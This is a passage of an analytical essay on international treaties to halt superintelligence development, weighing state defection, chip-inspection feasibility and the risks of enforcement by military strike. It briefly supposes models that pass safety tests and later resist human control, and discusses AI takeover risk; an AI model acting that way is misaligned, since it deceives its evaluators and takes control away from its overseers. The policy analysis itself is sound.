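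On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the text has no deadlines or shared risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even a strict text would have left out much of the most advanced AI development.

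### Whether states would keep to a halt

Thierer (2023) argues in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* that a global regulator would be "unwise and unlikely to work". Thierer wrote the study for the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank. It predicts that many countries would never give up AI capabilities while their adversaries were improving theirs. Thierer thinks the United States should instead keep up with its rivals, talk to them constantly, and rely on informal rules and professional standards. Scholefield and colleagues cite other researchers who also consider a treaty infeasible in the near future and would rather strengthen existing institutions.

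MIRI responds that superintelligence differs from a nuclear weapon because it would threaten the country that built it. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat. If it thought a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning the race would be good, it should prefer a halt that everyone observes when the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, which would narrowly favour the halt. At the superforecasters' estimate of about 0.4 per cent, the catastrophe would have to be roughly 250 times as bad as winning would be good to justify the halt.

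How tempted a country is to defect therefore depends largely on how dangerous its leaders think AI is. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in 2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. In September 2026 Trump dismissed AI takeover as a hoax, which suggests that Thierer's prediction still holds. New evidence could change leaders' minds, especially evidence that models had passed safety tests and later resisted human control.

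A halt would achieve little unless nearly every country joined. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. Refusing chips to countries outside the agreement would give them a strong reason to join. Research cited by Scholefield and colleagues found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include ways to enforce them, which favours agreements built around access to chips.

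### Whether inspectors would find a secret project

Even a government that sincerely wanted to halt AI development would want proof that its rivals had stopped. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 H100 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000 and expects that finding fewer than 100 would be quite difficult.

At half speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass the forbidden threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, but a model trained with that much computation would not be a superintelligence by the standards of 2025. The same chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, and informers or spies might expose the project in that time. MIRI's draft offers asylum to people who report violations. The low threshold therefore provides a safety margin, but only as long as the ban on research prevents the development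 of methods that need less computation.

Progress since 2025 has weakened another part of the plan. MIRI would let people keep using existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, which suggests that this is no longer true. A treaty signed now would probably have to control the use of the strongest existing models as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues had warned that controls on use would be more invasive, and MIRI was unsure how difficult they would be.

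Governments could test much of this before signing a treaty. One country could hide groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips and invite foreign inspectors to look for them. Engineers could run a mixture of training and ordinary use in a data centre and see whether inspectors could distinguish the two using only power and network readings. Researchers could also measure how well they can train a model across small groups of chips in different cities, though publishing a successful method would help anyone trying to evade the treaty.

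### Who would restrain the enforcer

Thierer also warns that global controls could restrict liberty, create hostility between countries, and block technologies that would reduce other dangers. MIRI's researchers partly agree. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four strategies and rates the risk of "bad lock-in", such as a lasting worldwide dictatorship, as middling for the halt and high for a race led by the American government. Scher and colleagues add that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more than chip inspections would.

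That reply works better for MIRI's plan than for MAGIC. MAGIC would have the only advanced AI in the world, so any government or faction able to seize the consortium would have a strong reason to do it. MIRI's technical body would have inspectors and records but no powerful model of its own. The conditional treaty would leave power with national governments, so there would be less to seize, but a government that ignored its own institute would also face less restraint.

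The greatest danger in MIRI's draft is the use of force. Any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could disable or destroy the chips without the Council's permission, though normally after trying sanctions and diplomacy. The Council would review the strike afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself. Members would promise not to treat a measured strike as aggression, but a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty would not be bound by that promise and might retaliate. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under a halt as low, which seems optimistic for an agreement enforced this way.

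MIRI argues that states would act against a mortal threat regardless of any treaty, and that written limits are safer than none. Its draft treaty forbids using a strike to seize territory or change a government, and requires the attacker to state publicly what would end the operation. These limits would be more convincing if a panel on which the attacker had no veto judged the evidence, before the strike if there was time. MIRI's inspectors would need a similar check, because a country that could block any large training run might use that power to hold back a commercial rival. Under the draft, inspectors can withhold approval without giving reasons, and the developer cannot appeal.
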